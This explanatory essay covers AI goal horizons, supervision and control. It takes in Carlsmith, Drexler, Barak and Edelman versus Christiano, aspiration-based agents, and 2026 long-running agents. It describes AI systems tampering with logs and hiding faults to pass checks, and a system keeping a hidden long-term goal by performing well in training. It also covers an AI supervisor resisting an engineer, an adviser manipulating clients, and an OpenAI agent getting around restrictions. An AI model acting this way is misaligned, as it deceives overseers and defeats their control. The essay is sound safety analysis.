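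## Who chooses the next desired state

Supervisors choose near-term targets to serve longer-term goals. A flight crew selects 10,000 feet because it wants to reach the next airport, and a power plant's owner sets this month's output with years of earnings in mind. A critic can therefore object that the long-term goal has only moved from the controller to its supervisor. If a long-term goal is dangerous in a machine, dividing that machine into a supervisor and a controller seems to reduce the danger very little.

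Giving a controller only near-term targets moves the long-term goal out of the machine, and it matters where that goal goes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to change a goal later. By this definition, someone who gives a machine one final goal and cannot revise it has lost some control even if the machine works perfectly, while someone who supplies a new target every hour still has that control. If that person holds the long-term goal, moving it out of the machine is the purpose of the arrangement.

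Chin and colleagues also require lower-level goals to be sufficiently aligned with the higher-level goals they serve. If the targets are wrong, a controller can meet every one and the system can still miss its overall goal.

### Three kinds of supervisor

Suppose a town's reservoir holds 300,000 cubic metres of water, which must last a 30-day dry season. A valve controller releases whatever amount its supervisor sets for the day, starting at 10,000 cubic metres. After ten days, a leak drains 40,000 cubic metres before engineers seal it. That leaves 160,000 for the remaining 20 days, or 8,000 a day.

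| Supervisor | Target after the leak | Does the whole system still pursue the 30-day goal? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who wants the water to last | 8,000 | Yes, through the engineer |
| A fixed schedule | 10,000 | No |
| An AI system trained to make the water last | 8,000 | Yes, through the AI system |
| An AI system trained only to propose daily targets that the engineer approves | 8,000, if the engineer can tell that this is right | Only as far as the engineer does |

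The valve controller is identical in all four rows. With the fixed schedule, the reservoir is empty after 26 days. Whoever wrote the schedule planned for the whole season, but nothing in the running system will change the targets to make the water last. A fixed schedule is therefore predictable and easy to check in advance, but it can't adapt to unexpected events.

In the third row, the objection succeeds. The engineer's wish to release 12,000 cubic metres on one day to fight a fire conflicts with the AI system's goal, so a capable system would have a reason to prevent the release. The valve controller's short horizon doesn't help, because the incentive argument now applies to the supervisor. Dividing the system into layers can still limit what the supervisor can do. If its only output is a number between 0 and 15,000, it has fewer ways to resist than a system that can also send emails and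 move money. A separate component can also check each target, as in the reactor design with a reference governor.

The fourth row resembles MONA, where the foresight comes from an overseer's approval. This arrangement works only if the engineer actually judges the proposals. An engineer who approves every number without looking has in effect let the AI system choose the targets. One reader of an essay on this subject asked how easily a human advised by an AI becomes a peripheral to it.

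### Doing long tasks with a short-horizon system

An engineer can divide 160,000 by 20 without help, but the arrangement would be much more valuable if people could use it to reach goals they don't know how to reach themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that they sometimes can. In his example, you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but have no idea how. An AI system can work out a plan and suggest each next step as circumstances change. The system optimizes only for the reward you give it for the current suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take over the reward process.

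If you can recognise a good next step, the system can best earn reward by suggesting one. You may then reach a goal a year away with its help, even though its own goals don't extend that far. Such a system has to think well ahead, like the language model predicting chess moves, but Carlsmith points out that it does so to be rewarded now, which removes the usual reason to gather power for later.

Carlsmith's argument relies on steps being easier to check than to invent. If the supervisor can be fooled, the system will suggest steps that look good and don't work. He regards this as less frightening than a plan for taking over, but it can still do harm. Suppose the project takes 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake that the supervisor misses. The chance of finishing without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.1% per step, it rises to about 95%. Mistakes that the supervisor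 can correct later do much less harm, so irreversible steps need the most careful checking.

Carlsmith lists several reasons why somebody might accept all this and remain pessimistic:

- The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people to check.
- Developers may be unable to control which goals a system ends up with.
- Somebody may turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-horizon one fairly easily.
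- Training a system directly on the long-term goal may simply work better.

He thinks many kinds of AI safety research could avoid these problems, because short-horizon systems could write papers, run brief experiments, find bugs and test security under supervision. But he also sees strong pressure to train AIs on longer horizons. A company that wants to maximize its profit over a year will be tempted to train an AI to do that.

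Even efforts to make AI harmless can create pressure to train long-horizon systems. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A rule against helping with bombs can simply constrain what the model does now, but no list of such rules will cover every slow harm. Carlsmith suggests that people could look for the remaining harms themselves when they review a system's proposals. Overall, he thinks people may well train long-horizon systems even where they could manage without them.

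### Bounded services

The third item on Carlsmith's list is a problem for anyone who relies only on a time limit. A short program that repeatedly asks a planner for the next step and carries it out could pursue a distant goal, even if the planner's own goal extends no further than its current answer. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes several other kinds of limits. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task with limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. For example, driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. In cancer research, one system runs experiments in particular laboratories and another writes up the results.

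Drexler argues that tasks bounded in time and resources don't naturally give a system instrumental goals such as acquiring power. Other limits, such as those on scope, can also stop quick harm. If its scope had excluded the input terminal and that limit had held, a service could not have taken over the terminal the way Holtman's paperclip agent did.

A system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task. Drexler's example is machine translation, where knowing more about history or chemistry improves the translation without giving the system a new task. He says it is an open question how many other tasks are like this. He also says the same broad knowledge would create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation maximising profit without constraints.

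Someone still has to decide which services to run and what to do with the results. Drexler contends that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, though they would depend on AI advice. He warns that optimising an AI adviser for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, and suggests that an adviser could instead present options with their expected costs, benefits and risks. Even then, he notes, competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to clients in harmful ways.

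He also proposes training models on sources such as news, fiction and legal records to predict what people would approve of. A supervisor can't check every step of every service, so the model could flag the steps that need attention. If the model predicted that people would care about an action but was uncertain whether they would approve, the system would ask them. This can catch a plan whose intended results are bad, but not results that nobody predicted, because people can approve of a predicted outcome even if the prediction is wrong.

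### Whether human strategists could keep up

Drexler's claim about competition is central to a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They accept that AI will far outperform people in many fields, but argue against comparing it with unaided people, because people will have AI tools too. They ask readers to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In their view, AI systems with long-term goals can take over only if the second firm has a large advantage over the first.

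Barak and Edelman doubt that it would, for much the same reason that the far end of a plan is uninformative. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both are little better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar, so extra intelligence helps an engineer more than a chief executive. They also argue that training suits short tasks, because developers need huge numbers of examples that they can grade quickly.

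As evidence about people, the essay cites Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in some professions with shorter-term work, such as medicine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote several of the most detailed replies, considered this the weakest part of the essay. Companies choose executives for qualities besides intelligence, which lowers their average score even if intelligence is very useful in the job. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point.

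Other readers questioned the comparison with the weather. One pointed out that the weather stays within a fixed range, while wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time, so an advantage in acquiring them might accumulate even though an advantage in forecasting would fade. Barak replied that simple rules predict such trends about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise over the long run.

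Another reader argued that an AI system with a long-term goal doesn't need a brilliant long-term plan, because it could use its short-term skills to carry out a crude one, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. This seems to me the stronger reply, because the long-term system would still be dangerous even if the whole argument about forecasting were correct. Barak and Edelman argue that short-horizon AI would also help defend against hacking, for example by producing software with mathematical proofs of its security. Christiano thought this plausible for computer security but expected other targets to be harder to protect.

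Like them, he expected AI to be relatively better at short, well-defined tasks, and thought that deliberately keeping systems narrow could postpone the worst dangers significantly, though not indefinitely. He mainly disagreed with them about whether systems trained on short tasks would keep short-term goals.

### How training could lengthen the horizon

In Christiano's first mechanism, a company wants an AI system to write good code. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its choices, or by running it and seeing how users respond in the first hour. Running it will probably teach the company more, especially if the system is a better programmer than its reviewers. But training on the first hour's results also rewards code that hides faults, alters logs or suppresses complaints for an hour.

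The company discovers some of this tampering later, perhaps because users stop returning. It then marks those cases as bad and trains on them. The table gives illustrative scores for a system trained this way, with a check after one week.

| Behaviour | Score in the first hour | Penalty after a week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Tampering that the check finds | 10 | −20 | −10 |
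| Tampering that the check misses | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Before the company introduced the check, both kinds of tampering scored 10, and nothing after the first hour affected the score. With the check, tampering is rewarded only if it stays hidden for a week. Training may teach the system to be honest, or it may teach it to avoid being caught, which requires looking a week ahead. If the company discovers the hidden tampering in an annual audit and trains on that as well, the same two outcomes are possible, but avoiding being caught now requires looking a year ahead. Each correction slightly favours a system with long-term goals, even though nobody wanted one.

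Even without training on late discoveries, the company could end up with systems that have long-term goals, because it keeps the ones it never catches tampering. The airline in the earlier example selected its autopilots in much the same way.

How much the system tampers depends on how hard tampering is to hide. If the system lost 3 points by hiding the fault for a week, tampering would score 7 and honest code would be the better choice. Edelman made the related objection that some tampering would always slip through and hurt the company, which would give it a strong reason to deal with the cause. Christiano also expected companies to notice, but he thought they would apply the quickest fix, which is more training of the same kind. Competition would make this worse, since a company that refused to use outcomes might fall behind one that used them. He guessed there was about a 40% chance of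 a significant problem of this type if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

Christiano's second mechanism doesn't depend on late checks. If a system happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and understands its situation, it will perform well on the training task so that training doesn't change the goal. Almost any long-term goal would lead to this good performance, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would. Behavioural tests can't distinguish the two kinds of system, because both do whatever scores best. Christiano called this speculative and put the chance of a serious problem that resisted simple fixes at about 25%.

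Edelman replied that a system with a suitable short-term goal should learn faster, because training improves it directly over many episodes, while a system with a distant goal has to work out in each episode why it should perform well. He added that a takeover would require nearly all the most capable systems to end up with distant goals. Christiano agreed that an occasional failure would be much less dangerous, but thought developers might still be unable to tell which systems were affected.

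Neither mechanism requires a system to be good at long-term planning, only to care about later results and use its short-term skills to affect them. So even if Barak and Edelman are right that people will remain competitive strategists, they could be wrong that short-term training keeps people safe. Christiano also doubted that people could supervise experts far more skilled than themselves, even if the experts cared only about today. He compared it to laypeople overseeing senior engineers at Amazon who want to look good today and don't care how their decisions look later.

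### Passing a target down to each step

Another approach lets the system plan the whole task but never asks it to maximise anything. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent that gets a target, called an aspiration, for the total of some quantity and turns it into a new target at each step. The agent must make the expected total equal to the target. If the expected total only had to be at least the target, the agent could succeed by maximising.

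The agent first uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest average totals it could achieve after each action. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, take the current target, or the nearest value to it that the action can deliver.
2. Pick one action whose value E₋ is no higher than the current target E, and one whose value E₊ is no lower.
3. Choose the second action with probability p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋), and otherwise the first. If all three values are equal, any probability will do.
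4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
5. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's value had in the action's range.

In the post's example, a household robot shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of getting there before closing time. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

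| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Value nearest to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6. If it walks, its target at the market is 3, so it buys three apples. On average, it buys 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

If the robot picks the pair "stay at home" and "take public transport", it takes public transport for certain, because that action's value equals the target of 2.5. This value is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. The higher target makes up for the trips on which it arrives too late, and the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

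The post proves that the step-by-step method always works if the model is correct and the original target is achievable. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, as Bellman's principle does. A much cruder method would also hit the average: the robot could get as many apples as possible with probability 5/12 and as few as possible otherwise, since 5/12 × 6 = 2.5. But the post points out that an agent using this cruder method to restore the Earth's temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step method doesn't have to go to either extreme, and it lets designers choose the two candidate actions for safety.

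*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as apples and money. The achievable averages then form a region with many dimensions, which is hard to calculate exactly. The extended method approximates this region with simplices, which generalize triangles to any number of dimensions, and passes the targets forward so that they always remain achievable.

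Aspiration-based design weakens an agent's incentive to acquire resources without shortening its planning horizon or objective horizon, which both cover the whole task. A robot that needs an average of 2.5 apples doesn't need an orchard. This protection depends on a modest target. With a target of 6, the robot has to walk and buy six apples every time, exactly as a maximiser would.

The household still sets the target for the whole task. With x apples left, it asks for an average of 21 + (5 − x) each week, to cover the 21 it eats and keep about five in reserve. The next target is 23 if three are left and 17 if nine are left. This rule is a fourth kind of supervisor, more flexible than a fixed schedule because it responds to the number of apples left. It keeps the household supplied for as long as it is in use and has no final stock of apples to reach.

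### Long-running agents in 2026

AI systems can now do much longer tasks than when Barak and Edelman wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

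These figures measure capability, not the objective horizon. A model could complete a 16-hour task while optimizing only for the reward at each step, like the adviser in Carlsmith's example, and a model that fails every task longer than ten minutes could still have a goal years away. The 16 hours also isn't the model's own working time, since a model may finish much faster than a person.

The length of training runs is more relevant to what a model learns to care about. In June 2026, Rohin Shah said that reinforcement learning covered a week at most. He expected models trained this way to pursue short-term reward rather than the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. Christiano's mechanisms suggest two ways that expectation could be wrong.

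OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for hours, days or even weeks. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish its task, and the company paused access. Existing safeguards checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can produce a result that nobody would approve. A supervisor who checks only the next step has the same problem. Barak had predicted that long-running systems would consist of short pieces whose progress people could understand, but someone would still need to check how the pieces fit together.

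OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work, after which the user decides whether to continue. The company also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. An agent that loses its instructions but retains its task keeps pursuing the task without its constraints. In the company's own replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no figures.

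OpenAI restored limited access, but the problems continued. In September 2026 it said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

In these long runs, the user sets one objective at the start and the model chooses its own next targets, perhaps for days. The user can still intervene, but mostly does so when the monitor raises an alarm. Air traffic controllers issue a new clearance at each stage of a flight, whereas this user may not make another decision until the work is finished.
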